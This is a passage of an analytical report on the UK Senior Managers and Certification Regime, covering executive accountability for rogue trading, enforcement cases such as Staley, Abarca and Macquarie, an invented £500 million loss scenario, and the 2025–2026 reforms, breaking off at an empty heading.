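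After the scandal over banks' manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards, which reached a similar conclusion in June 2013. The FCA (2013) summarised the commission's view that people at failing banks had "claimed ignorance or hid behind collective decision-making", and that there was often little realistic prospect of action against the most senior. The commission's chairman said they had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall", according to Mondaq. UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* explains that the commission proposed a new regime that would assign a bank's most important responsibilities to specific individuals. The government agreed that the old regime had failed, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime replaced it for banks in 2016.

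A written record of responsibilities would have helped at UBS, where nobody had settled who was monitoring the desk. It is less obvious that one would have helped the FSA against Pottage. The FSA lost that case because it could not show that a reasonable chief executive would have acted sooner, and a list of Pottage's duties would not have proved that. A lawyer commenting in Out-Law's *FSA "did not establish misconduct" from alleged CEO compliance failures, tribunal says* said the regulator would in future have to show a line of responsibility from the manager to the failing, but Pottage was the chief executive, and the tribunal's decision to clear him did not depend on someone else being in charge.

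## The Senior Managers and Certification Regime: how it works

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards published its final report, *Changing banking for good*, in June 2013, fourteen months after a tribunal cleared John Pottage of failing to supervise his part of UBS. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which has applied to banks since 7 March 2016, follows most of the commission's proposals for holding individuals responsible. The main exception is the burden of proof. The commission wanted executives to have to show that they had acted reasonably, but the government left regulators to show that they had not.

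### What the commission found

The commission thought that executives often had good reason to stay ignorant. They knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, and so "promptly donned the blindfolds". When they clearly had known, they said the decision was collective. The commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together. The commission wanted to give executives a reason to find out what was happening in their part of the bank.

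The commission was responding less to rogue trading than to the financial crisis, in which the government's cash outlay on rescuing banks peaked at £133 billion, to the rigging of Libor, and to the mis-selling of payment protection insurance to millions of customers. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) still traces the regime to the crisis and Libor. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn noted that the former heads of RBS and HBOS, two of the rescued banks, were censured mainly by losing their knighthoods.

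In those scandals, staff who sold worthless insurance were doing what their managers paid them to do, whereas a rogue trader hides his trading from the bank. But in both cases managers benefit from profits they have not looked into, so a rule that makes them look could help with either.

Britain had considered a similar rule twenty years earlier, after rogue trading caused the collapse of Barings. The Securities and Futures Authority, then one of the City's regulators, proposed to hold senior executives automatically responsible for any similar failure. According to *SFA Eases Proposals On Individual Accountability For Bank Failures*, it then went ahead only with a plan to make firms name the executives responsible for compliance.

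### Who answers for what

A bank cannot appoint anyone to a "senior management function" until the regulators have approved that person as fit and proper. These functions include the chief executive, the heads of finance, risk, internal audit and operations, the chair of the board and the chairs of its main committees. The head of a "key business area", a division large enough to endanger the bank, also needs approval, even if he or she reports to another senior manager. At a bank with a big trading business, this usually includes the person who runs it, whether he or she works in London or New York.

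Some duties come with a particular job; the head of finance, for example, is responsible for the bank's financial resources. The regulators also publish a list of "prescribed responsibilities", which the bank must divide among its senior managers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) gives the bank's culture, whistleblowing and outsourcing as examples. The commission wanted responsibilities assigned to named individuals because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". Under its proposal, banks could still use committees and delegate work, but the named person would remain responsible for what a committee or subordinate did.

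Two documents record this. A statement of responsibilities sets out what one senior manager is responsible for. The bank sends it to the regulators and updates it when the job changes significantly. A management responsibilities map shows how the statements fit together and who reports to whom. At UBS, moving Kweku Adoboli's desk into another division would probably have meant changing two executives' statements, but changing them would not alone have redirected the reports on cancelled trades.

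The documents may also help prosecutors. To convict a large company of a crime, prosecutors have traditionally had to prove that someone who counted as its "directing mind and will" had the necessary intent, which is very hard in a bank with a complex management structure. Ryder, Johnson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Review of the senior managers & certification regime* that a clear record of who was in charge makes such a person easier to identify.

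Below senior level, the bank itself must certify that anyone whose job could seriously harm the bank or its customers is fit and proper, first on appointment and then every year. Proprietary traders, who trade with the bank's own money, need a certificate, so a trader in Adoboli's position would probably hold one today. About 139,000 people in British finance had certificates in June 2025.

This division of labour sharply reduced the number of people that regulators vet themselves. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) estimated that banks and the largest investment firms had 35,000 approved persons under the old rules, of whom about 3,100 would become senior managers and 32,000 certified staff. However, banks now judge their own traders, and they can get this wrong, as Allfirst did with John Rusnak.

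Conduct rules apply to senior managers, certified staff and most other employees. They include acting with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers have four further rules. Two require them to take reasonable steps to keep their business under effective control and to make sure it complies with regulation. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* lists the other two, which are to delegate only to appropriate people and oversee them effectively, and to disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told. Achilles Macris broke an older version of the disclosure rule in the "London Whale" case.

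A bank that hires a senior manager or a certified employee must obtain regulatory references from previous employers, which cover misconduct as well as dates of employment. This makes it harder for a trader to leave a disciplinary record behind by changing banks.

The regime reached different parts of the industry at different times:

| Date | Firms |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms |
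| December 2018 | insurers, whose most senior staff had been under a similar regime since 2016 |
| December 2019 | most other financial firms, such as asset managers and financial advisers |

Parliament legislated in 2023 to allow the regime to be extended to exchanges and clearing houses, but in July 2025 the government said it had no plans to extend it for the time being. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out how the government will loosen the regime.

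Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes the regime as a move from collective to individual responsibility that also extended liability beyond directors to many more of a bank's decision-makers.

### What the regulator has to prove

The regulators can discipline a senior manager for breaking a conduct rule, or for being knowingly concerned in a breach by the bank. They could do much the same to an approved person. The new power is the "duty of responsibility", which took effect on 10 May 2016 according to Brandman and Paley, in *'Reasonable steps' for senior managers*. Under the FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, the part of its handbook that covers the duty, it must prove three things:

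1. The bank broke a regulatory requirement.
2. At the time, the senior manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred.
3. The senior manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it.

A trading loss alone, however large, does not satisfy the first condition. If a trader found an ingenious way round sound controls, the bank may have broken no rule, and then no manager is liable under the duty. Even if the bank has accepted a fine, a senior manager who was not a party to its case can argue that it did nothing wrong. This matters because a bank can get a discount by settling early, as UBS did. Firms and individuals who commented on the draft guidance welcomed this protection, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017).

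The FCA decides who was responsible by looking at the statement of responsibilities and the management responsibilities map, as well as minutes, e-mails, telephone recordings and organisation charts. An executive who runs a desk therefore can't avoid responsibility for it by drafting a narrow statement.

For the third condition, the FCA compares the manager with a competent person who had the same job at the same time. Its guidance lists 18 considerations, which cover the following:

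- The manager's role, including whether it was executive, the size and complexity of the business, how long the manager had been in post, and whether there had been a proper handover.
- What the manager knew, or should have known, about regulators' concerns, and whether he or she considered the available information with care and reached a reasonable conclusion.
- Whether the manager assessed the controls on arrival and monitored them afterwards, asked for adequate reports and explanations, took independent advice where appropriate, and considered the risks before expanding or reorganising the business.
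- Whether the manager adequately monitored very profitable trades and the people who made them, as well as unusual transactions.
- Whether the manager delegated to capable people and kept overseeing them, made reporting lines clear, had procedures for reviewing staff competence, and arranged orderly handovers.
- Whether the manager was properly informed before taking part in a committee's decision, and contributed to it with reasonable care.
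- Whether the manager put adequate controls in place, dealt promptly with suspected breaches, followed the firm's procedures where appropriate, and met his or her other legal duties.

Several of these apply to past rogue trading cases, including Barings, Allfirst, Société Générale and UBS, where managers failed to find out how a trader was making so much money. The point about committees counters the Orient Express defence, because a member can no longer rely simply on others having agreed.

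The test, however, is still whether the manager behaved reasonably, and the old Principle 7 also required senior managers to take reasonable steps. The FCA must prove its case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), as A&O Shearman's *Individual Accountability* (2015) explains. For breaches of the conduct rules, the FCA's guidance says it will act only if the individual was personally culpable, not merely because something went wrong in that person's area. That passage does not apply to the duty of responsibility, but this probably makes little practical difference, because a manager who took reasonable steps is safe under either route. The documents are a bigger change, because they make it much easier to show who was responsible.

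### The reversed burden of proof

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had wanted a stronger rule. Once a regulator had won or settled a case against a bank, and had shown that a senior person's responsibilities were directly relevant, that person would have to show that they had taken all reasonable steps. Anyone who could not would face the full range of civil penalties, including a ban from the industry. Because the case against the bank would have to come first, the commission also wanted the three-year time limit for acting against individuals to be extendable.

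Parliament put a version of the reversed burden of proof into the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*. In October 2015, five months before the regime was due to start, the government announced that it would replace the reversed burden with the duty of responsibility. It never brought the original provision into force.

HM Treasury gave proportionality as the main reason. The government had decided to extend the regime to nearly 60,000 more firms, most of them much smaller and simpler than banks, and wanted one rule for all of them. It also pointed to credit unions, which often rely on volunteers to fill senior roles. The Treasury's estimates give this point some support, since credit unions would have about 6,450 of the 10,050 senior managers in the regime's first phase, twice as many as the banks and large investment firms.

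But that argument supports exempting credit unions and has little bearing on a bank with thousands of traders. The regulators had already written lighter requirements for banks, building societies and credit unions with less than £250 million of assets. The government could have used a similar threshold for the burden of proof, though this would have created two standards.

Some critics also argued that a reversed burden of proof would violate the presumption of innocence in the European Convention on Human Rights. A&O Shearman reported a concern that good candidates would refuse senior jobs or demand more pay for the risk, though it also noted that Germany had a similar presumption and had successfully taken action against executives under it. CMS's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) argued more broadly that the commission had been heavily influenced by misconduct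 under an old regulator whose supervision had been lax. Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, worried that executives would collect paperwork to prove their diligence instead of changing how their banks behaved.

In *UK invites more bank failures by backtracking on executive liability*, the economist John Kay (2015) attacked the decision and blamed it on intensive lobbying by banks. He thought the human rights objection misunderstood the executive's offence, which in his view was to be in charge of an activity in which wrongdoing took place. He compared it to an offence of running a den of thieves. The prosecution would have to prove that the place was a den of thieves and that the defendant ran it, but not that the defendant stole anything. Believing that the place was honest would be no defence. He also thought Britain would be better off without talented managers who might leave the country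 to avoid responsibility for their subordinates.

Kay took Bailey's worry about paperwork more seriously but drew the opposite conclusion. He suggested that the commission should perhaps have allowed no reasonable-steps defence. Executives would then be strictly liable, regulators would act only in the worst cases, and paperwork would be much less useful as a defence.

Strict liability would give executives a powerful reason to look for wrongdoing, but it could also punish them for problems they inherited. John Pottage would have been liable for weak controls that he found on arrival, unless the regulator chose not to pursue him. Strict liability might also encourage concealment of the kind seen at Daiwa, because an executive who discovered a hidden loss would already be liable for it, however well he then behaved. Kay himself cites the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to argue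 that punishing junior staff for the failures of a complex system encourages cover-ups, and the same could be true of punishing their bosses. Reversing the burden of proof would be a compromise between strict liability and the present rule, because an executive who acted reasonably and could show it would not be liable.

### A decision that causes a bank to fail

The commission also proposed a crime of reckless misconduct in the management of a bank. It wanted prosecutors to use it only for the most serious failings, such as a bank failure that cost taxpayers a great deal or a scandal that seriously harmed customers. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* is narrower, because it applies only when a bank, a building society or one of the largest investment firms fails. A senior manager commits the offence if:

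- he or she takes or agrees to a decision about how the institution is to carry on its business, or fails to take available steps to prevent one
- he or she is aware at the time that carrying out the decision may cause the institution to fail
- his or her conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position
- carrying out the decision does cause the failure

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison. The offence has been in force since 7 March 2016, and there is no known prosecution under it.

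The offence would be hard to prosecute. It applies only if an institution has failed, and prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular decision caused the failure, when banks usually fail for several reasons at once. The explanatory notes to the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* confirm that this causal link is essential. The manager must also have been aware of the risk, so ignorance is a complete defence, even though it was the excuse that had most annoyed the commission.

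The commission knew that convictions would be difficult, but hoped that the threat of prison would make executives pause. Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, shared the hope but doubted that the effect would last, particularly if prosecutors brought no cases or lost one. A research paper on the FCA's website raised the possibility that the offence was "unprosecutable" and would only encourage managers to find ways of avoiding it. The offence has even less bearing on rogue trading. It applies only when a bank fails, and most banks survive their rogue traders. It also requires that the manager knew of the risk, whereas the Barings directors, whose bank did fail, were banned for knowing too little about Leeson's business.

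### An invented case: a hidden loss of £500 million

Suppose a trader on the share index desk of a London bank hides his losses for a year behind fictitious trades, which he cancels before anyone confirms them. A clerk then telephones one of the supposed counterparties, and the bank discovers a loss of £500 million, which it survives. During the year, the desk's declared profit had risen from £10 million to £60 million. A monthly report had shown more and more cancelled trades, but nobody had followed it up. Two months before the discovery, the executive committee had rejected, because of the cost, a proposal to limit the desk's gross positions.

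The FCA finds that the bank did not take reasonable care to control its business, which meets the first condition. It can pursue the trader and his immediate supervisor under the conduct rules. Neither is a senior manager, so the duty of responsibility does not apply to them. It does apply to four of their superiors:

| Senior manager | What the statement covers | Evidence that would help | What investigators find |
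|---|---|---|---|
| Head of markets | The desk, its profits and its supervision | A record that she asked why profit had risen sixfold and had someone independent check the answer | An e-mail congratulating the trader |
| Head of operations | Confirming trades and reviewing cancellations | Proof that he delegated to a capable manager and checked that staff acted on the monthly report | Diary entries for monthly meetings with that manager, but no minutes |
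| Chief risk officer | Limits on trading and the measurement of risk | Written warnings about the desk's limits, and signs that she pressed the point | Her proposal for a gross limit, and a later e-mail raising it with the chair of the board's risk committee |
| Chief executive | The whole bank, including supervision of the other three | An early review of the bank's controls, and careful questions before the committee voted | Three months in the job, a review under way, and one question about the cost of the limit |

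The FCA has its strongest case against the head of markets, who ignored an obvious warning about a very profitable trader. It has almost no case against the chief risk officer, who saw the problem and took it to the board. The chief executive is harder to judge, and a tribunal could reasonably decide either way. Like Pottage, he was new and had started a review, but he also voted against the limit after asking only what it would cost.

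The result for the head of operations depends on the burden of proof. He says he asked about cancelled trades at every meeting, and his subordinate can't remember. Without minutes or other evidence, the FCA cannot show that he failed to supervise, so he is not liable. Under the reversed burden he would have been liable, because he could not have shown that he did supervise. That would have been the right result only if he never asked. The case also shows why Bailey expected more paperwork. A few lines of minutes would have protected the head of operations whether or not the meetings achieved anything.

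Under the Approved Persons Regime, the FCA would have asked much the same question about each manager's behaviour, but would have found it harder to establish who was in charge. Suppose the trader also answered to a product head in New York, who set the desk's strategy and its bonuses. The head of markets and the product head could each have said that the other was supervising the trader. Under the SM&CR, the head of markets has signed a statement that she is responsible for the desk. She can still argue that the bank worked differently in practice, but the e-mail congratulating the trader suggests she treated him as part of her team. She is therefore more likely to face a penalty than she would have been before 2016. The new rules probably make little difference to the other three managers, whose responsibilities were never really in dispute.

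If the £500 million loss had caused the bank to fail, prosecutors could also have considered the criminal offence. The only obvious basis for a prosecution is the committee's vote against the gross limit. Prosecutors would have had to prove that the committee's members knew when they voted that trading without the limit might cause the bank to fail. They would also have had to prove that the vote, as well as the trader's fraud, caused the failure.

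## The UK regime in use: sanctions and cutbacks, 2016 to 2026

In the first ten years of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, British regulators punished only a few senior managers, and no known penalty concerned rogue trading. In the closest case, a trader at Macquarie Bank's London branch hid his losses behind fictitious trades, and the regulator penalised only the trader and the bank. Since July 2025 the government and the regulators have been cutting the regime back, mainly to save firms money.

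### Counting the penalties

The FCA opened 68 investigations into senior managers between 2017 and 2024, according to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*. It closed 35 and issued final notices, which confirm a penalty, to two people. One was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. The consultancy Bovill had earlier obtained figures showing 64 investigations and one enforcement action, a rate that Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* put at 1.5 per cent. GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR* identifies that action as Staley's 2018 fine.

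The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also brings cases of its own. It fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, in 2023, and has since fined Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank, £118,808 for failings in how he ran the bank. At least three bank executives have now been fined under the regime. The Treasury estimated in 2015 that there were about 3,100 senior managers at banks and the largest investment firms, which would give each manager roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being fined in any one year.

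An investigation is much more likely than a fine, and it can harm a manager even if it ends without a sanction. Some of the FCA's cases lasted for years, and few firms will want to hire an executive who is under investigation.

But the FCA also opened fewer new investigations. The law firm HSF Kramer obtained figures showing that the FCA opened 12 cases against senior managers in 2022, 11 in 2023 and only one in the first ten months of 2024, when it was deliberately reducing its caseload. In November 2024 the FCA had 26 open investigations into possible breaches of the regime, 23 of them into senior managers.

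The FCA's later enforcement totals don't list senior managers separately. FCA's *Enforcement data* gives 30 final notices and 17 criminal convictions for 2025/26, compared with 37 and 5 the year before, with more than three-quarters of the work aimed at financial crime. Sources conflict on how often the FCA now pursues individuals. Financial Institutions News' *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026) reports that six of the 23 operations the FCA opened between June and December 2025, about a quarter, were into individuals only. The law firm Stephenson Harwood puts cases solely against individuals at under 1 per cent of new matters. Six cases would be under 1 per cent only if the FCA had opened more than 600, so the two sources must be counting different things. Neither figure shows how many of the individuals were senior managers.

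The campaign group Transparency Task Force argued in its *TTF response to HM Treasury consultation on SMCR* (2023) that the lack of a "material number of sanctions" called for further measures, including a statutory body to oversee the FCA. The low number of penalties could also mean that executives now take more care. However, the FCA was suspicious enough to open 68 investigations, and at least 33 of the 35 it closed ended without a final notice. Some of those managers presumably did nothing wrong. Others may have avoided a penalty because the FCA could not prove what they should have done, which is why its predecessor lost its case against John Pottage. Nobody outside the FCA can tell how many managers belong in each group.

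### Staley and Abarca

| Senior manager | Regulator and year | Penalty | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, Barclays | FCA and PRA, 2018 | £642,430 | Act with due skill, care and diligence |
| Carlos Abarca, TSB | PRA, 2023 | £81,620 | Take reasonable steps to make sure one's area complies with regulation |
| Jes Staley, Barclays | FCA, 2023; tribunal ruling, 2025 | £1.1 million and a ban | Act with integrity; be open with regulators; disclose what they would reasonably expect to know |

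Staley's first case began in June 2016, when Barclays received an anonymous letter criticising a recently hired banker and Staley's part in hiring him. Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written it, but they failed. The regulators found that he had an obvious conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the matter. They did not accuse him of lacking integrity, and he stayed in his job, though Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000.

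His second case concerned the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about the two men's relationship. In a letter that Staley had approved, Barclays replied that they were not close and had last been in contact well before Staley joined the bank in December 2015. In fact Staley had described Epstein in e-mails as one of his deepest friends, and they were in touch only days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015. The FCA decided to ban him from senior posts in finance and to fine him £1.8 million. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld the ban and the finding that he had acted without integrity, but reduced the fine. As with Achilles Macris and the "London Whale" trades, the regulator won by showing that an executive had let it be misled.

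Abarca's case is a better guide to whether regulators can punish poor supervision. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts from a system belonging to its former owner, Lloyds, to one built by Sabis, part of the Spanish group Sabadell, which then owned TSB. The new system failed at once, many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts, and service did not return to normal until December. The FCA and PRA fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022.

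Abarca was the senior manager responsible for TSB's technology, including the work it outsourced. The PRA found that he had not made sure TSB kept reassessing Sabis's ability to do the job or obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready. The Barings judgment had required much the same of directors.

The case against Abarca was easier to prove than the case against Pottage. Pottage, as a new chief executive, had to work out which of many controls might be faulty, whereas Abarca had one very large project with a set date and a supplier he could question. Abarca also settled for a 30 per cent discount, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what he should have done. The PRA fined him almost five years after the system failed.

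The regulators did not use the duty of responsibility, the regime's main new power, against Abarca or Staley. They relied on conduct rules that closely resemble the old principles for approved persons, so they might have won all three cases under the pre-2016 rules. The written record of who is responsible for what probably helped against Abarca, but it can have made little difference to the cases against Staley, which concerned his own actions.

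Crispin Odey, a hedge fund founder, is fighting a similar case. Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond* (2026) reports that the FCA decided in March 2025 to fine him £1.8 million and ban him for lack of integrity, and that he referred the decision to the Upper Tribunal. The FCA accuses him of obstructing his firm's disciplinary process, so this case too concerns an executive's own behaviour rather than his supervision of others.

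### Fictitious trades at Macquarie

Between June 2020 and February 2022, Travis Klein, a metals trader at Macquarie in London, recorded more than 400 fictitious trades to hide his losses. The bank lost about $58 million unwinding the positions. In November 2024 the FCA fined Macquarie £13 million for the weak controls that had allowed him to continue. It banned Klein from the industry and would also have fined him £72,000 if he had been able to pay.

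The bank's fine was more than a quarter of the loss, compared with about 2 per cent at UBS and less than a thousandth at Société Générale. Banks therefore now face a more serious penalty for a rogue trader than they did in 2008, at least where the loss is fairly small.

The FCA has published no penalty against any of Klein's superiors or any senior manager at Macquarie. It did find that the bank had broken the rules on controls, and the bank's records should have shown which executive was responsible for the desk. If the FCA considered a case under the duty of responsibility, the obstacle was probably proving that the executive had failed to take reasonable steps.

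The FCA may instead have examined the managers' conduct and found it reasonable, or decided that a $58 million loss did not justify a long tribunal case. It may also be investigating someone now, since investigations into individuals can take years and it rarely announces them. The absence of a penalty is therefore weak evidence about how Klein's managers behaved, and one case can't show that the duty of responsibility is useless against rogue trading.

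But the case shows that, under the new regime, a bank can accept a large fine over a rogue trader without any executive having to explain in public what he or she did to stop him. If the government had not dropped the reversed burden of proof, the responsible executive would have had to give that explanation once Macquarie had settled.

### The first round of cuts

Firms complained mostly about the regime's paperwork, although several also told the Treasury that personal accountability put off candidates from the United States. The previous government announced a review in December 2022. In November 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, credited the regime with improving standards but acknowledged its administrative cost, as HM Treasury recalled when it opened its own consultation the following July. The reforms have two phases because the regulators could change some rules themselves but needed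 Parliament to change others:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2025 | The Treasury, the FCA and the PRA publish consultations |
| 22 April 2026 | The FCA and PRA publish their first-phase rules, and the Treasury confirms its plans for legislation |
| 19 May 2026 | The Financial Services and Markets Bill has its first reading in the House of Lords |
| September 2026 | The bill reaches the House of Commons |
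| 22 October 2026 | The FCA and PRA open the second-phase consultation |
| 22 January 2027 | Responses are due |
| First half of 2027 | The FCA expects to publish final rules |
| Second half of 2027 | The FCA proposes to bring the new rules into force |

When the consultations opened, Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, said the changes would reduce the burden "without diluting accountability", according to an announcement by the FCA (2025). The first-phase rules largely bear him out. FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026) lists changes such as these:

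- A firm that has to replace a senior manager unexpectedly gets 12 weeks to apply for approval of a candidate. Previously it had 12 weeks to apply and obtain the approval. The stand-in can stay until the regulator decides, and must follow the senior managers' conduct rules.
- A firm can certify a member of staff by e-mail, as part of the annual appraisal, and no longer needs several overlapping certificates for the same person. This removes about 15 per cent of certification roles.
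- Criminal records checks on candidates for senior posts stay valid for six months instead of three.
- A firm can wait up to six months before sending the regulators an updated statement of responsibilities, and then needs to send only the latest version.

The last of these could matter in a rogue trading case. UBS moved Kweku Adoboli's desk to a new division in April 2011 and discovered his losses in September. Under the 2026 rule, the FCA might have heard about the reorganisation only after the loss, too late to ask who was now reading the desk's reports. Firms must still keep a full record of who was responsible and when, so investigators would have the evidence afterwards. Some firms preferred the old rule because they feared missing the new deadline or letting the statements become inconsistent with the map that shows how they fit together.

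Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, dismissed the first-phase changes as "tweaks" and urged firms to press for more in the second.

### Ending certification

The government and the regulators want to halve the regime's burden. HM Treasury says this requires changes to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which contains the regime's basic requirements. The government plans to remove the certification rules from the Act, along with the detailed provisions on statements of responsibilities and firms' duties to report breaches of the conduct rules and train staff in them. It would also let the regulators choose some senior posts for which a firm need only vet the candidate itself and notify them of the appointment.

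Even after this change, the FCA and PRA could restore any of these requirements through their own rulebooks, and some firms worried that they would. The Treasury also dropped a proposed power to reduce the number of senior management functions, after its lawyers and the regulators concluded that the regulators already had it.

The bill is not yet law. The Lords finished their committee stage in July, according to A&O Shearman's *Financial Services and Markets Bill concludes Lords committee stage* (2026). UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) lists amendments for debate in a Commons committee on 24 and 26 November, and more notices of amendments on 27 November. Simmons & Simmons had thought, in *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026), that the bill could receive royal assent by the end of the year, but most of its provisions would take effect only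 when the Treasury chose.

On 22 October 2026, before the legislation had passed, the regulators proposed to end certification for about 139,000 people, who perform about 261,000 certified functions. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that the proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, or about 53 per cent of what they spend on complying with the regime. That implies a current cost of around £430 million a year. The FCA puts the net benefit over ten years at £1.91 billion, after £61.7 million in transition costs. Firms would still have to check that relevant employees are competent and suitable.

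The proposals would also replace approval with notification for some senior posts at banks and other large firms. Norman (2026), in *Braddick sets out banking watchdog vision with £2bn overhaul*, reports that this would apply to non-executive roles and that the core executives would still need prior approval. Managers appointed by notification would still be subject to the duty of responsibility and the senior managers' conduct rules, so the FCA could punish them as before.

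### Whether the cuts would let more rogue traders through

The FCA itself warns that less oversight could leave regulators with less information and fewer tools for preventing harm. It is relying on firms' continuing duties and senior managers' accountability to make up for this.

A significant majority of the 58 responses to the Treasury's consultation favoured taking certification out of the Act. Large firms said they had to make thousands of individual assessments each year, and several called the certificate a formality that added little to what they already recorded. Most of the named respondents were firms or their trade bodies, which bear the cost, so the size of the majority is weak evidence against certification. *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the Lloyd's Market Association, an insurance trade body, wants the October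 proposals to take effect sooner.

The firms have a good case when it comes to rogue trading. A rogue trader has usually deceived the people who would certify him, as John Rusnak did at Allfirst. Klein hid his trades for 20 months. If he held a certificate, as traders in his position usually do, Macquarie must have renewed it at least once during that time.

The savings are also large compared with the losses from rogue trading. UBS's loss in 2011 was worth about £1.5 billion at the time. Savings of £230 million a year would cover an additional loss of that size every six or seven years, and such losses have been much rarer than that in London. Shareholders would receive most of the savings and bear most of the losses, so by Goodhart's reasoning they can be left to decide how carefully to vet a trader.

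However, most certified staff aren't traders, and some of them can do far more damage to customers. Banks paid about £38 billion in compensation for mis-sold payment protection insurance, more than 160 times the projected annual savings. A small minority of respondents argued that certification reinforces individual responsibility below the senior managers, and that standards would diverge without it, particularly at smaller firms. It is unclear whether yearly certification would have prevented the mis-selling, since managers were paying salespeople to do it.

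Critics worry more about the senior appointments. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that notification could let in unsuitable people. Some respondents to the Treasury thought a group's headquarters might push a British subsidiary to appoint someone unsuitable, and that regulators would lose track of turnover among senior people. The government answers that regulators could still intervene after an appointment, and could require a particular firm to seek approval even for a post that normally needed only notification.

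That answer works only if the regulators know which firms to worry about. If pre-approval remains for the executives who run trading and the risk department, the change would have little direct effect on the supervision of traders, but it could still matter on the board. In the invented case of the £500 million loss, the chief risk officer took her concerns about the trading limit to the chair of the board's risk committee, a non-executive. She needed a chair who understood the warning and was willing to press the chief executive about it. Under the October proposals, the bank might be able to appoint a chair without the regulators first judging whether that person could do the job.

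Regulators would also receive fewer reports of staff who break the rules. At present a firm must notify them when it disciplines someone for breaching a conduct rule. Firms told the Treasury that this requirement covered trivial cases and that they didn't know what the regulators did with the information. Under the October proposals, a firm would have to report a case involving most staff below senior level only if it ended in a final written warning or dismissal, and could take up to 14 months to do so. A bank would not normally have to report a trader's first formal warning for exceeding his limits. By contrast, Christine Lagarde's report on the Société Générale loss had suggested a duty to report serious breaches.

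## Whether accountable executives behaved differently: Britain and Australia

British regulators have punished too few senior managers for the penalties to show whether the SM&CR changed how executives behave. Regulators, trade bodies and academics have instead surveyed people who work under the regime, and most respondents say that senior managers now take more care. Researchers in Australia, which introduced a similar regime in 2018, got similar answers. But almost all the respondents work for regulated firms, and nobody seems to have compared banks under such a regime with similar banks outside one.

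### What British firms reported

In early 2020 the PRA surveyed 140 banks and insurers for its evaluation of the regime, and 120 replied. Each firm received one set of questions for the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime and another for the department that did the work. Among the senior managers, 94 per cent said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96 per cent of the departments. Fewer senior managers, 83 per cent, saw an improvement in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

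The firms that did not reply can't explain this result, because about four-fifths of the 140 would still have been positive if all 20 of them had disagreed. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem. Managers who ran the programme were answering the regulator that designed it, which gave them two reasons to call it a success. The PRA acknowledged the difficulty of surveying firms that it regulates and advised some caution.

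The narrower questions are more informative because their answers varied. About 94 per cent of firms said the regime had improved handovers between senior staff, but only 17 per cent said it had helped them retain people. Better handovers could matter for rogue trading. When UBS moved Kweku Adoboli's desk to a new division in 2011, nobody made specific arrangements to hand over the monitoring.

The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* (2019) draws on interviews with 45 people at 15 banks and building societies, and with trade bodies and the regulators' staff. The FCA did not check their accounts against documents. Senior managers could explain what they were accountable for, but many were unsure what "reasonable steps" meant in their own business and wanted more guidance. Many firms could not describe what a breach of the conduct rules would look like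 in their business, and most could not show that their assessments of certified staff worked. These admissions are probably more reliable than the firms' positive comments, because firms had little reason to invent them.

UK Finance's *SMCR* describes a third survey, which the industry body ran with the law firm Ashurst three years after the regime began. According to Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, 60 senior managers at 25 institutions took part, and UK Finance concluded that banks had become more cautious and that senior managers were concentrating on their own responsibilities. It found less evidence of change among other staff, and the FCA also thought that some firms had made less progress below senior level. This weakness matters for rogue trading because at both Société Générale and UBS, fairly junior staff first saw the discrepancies and had to decide whether to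 tell anyone.

Commercial polls produced lower figures. FF News' *Increased Personal Liability has been good for the UK Financial Services* reports that the consultancy Duff & Phelps polled nearly 200 executives around the regime's first anniversary in 2017. Of these, 55 per cent thought it had been good for their part of the industry and 15 per cent thought it had been bad. FF News' *Increased Liability Good for FS Industry, Research Shows* reports that 71 per cent were positive in a LexisNexis poll of nearly 200 specialists in financial crime. Both companies sell compliance services, so they had no obvious motive to understate support for the regime. The polls asked different people a different question, and the earlier one came when the regime was new, but the gap between 55 and 94 per cent suggests that the result depends heavily on who runs the poll and who answers it.

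### Evidence from employees and records

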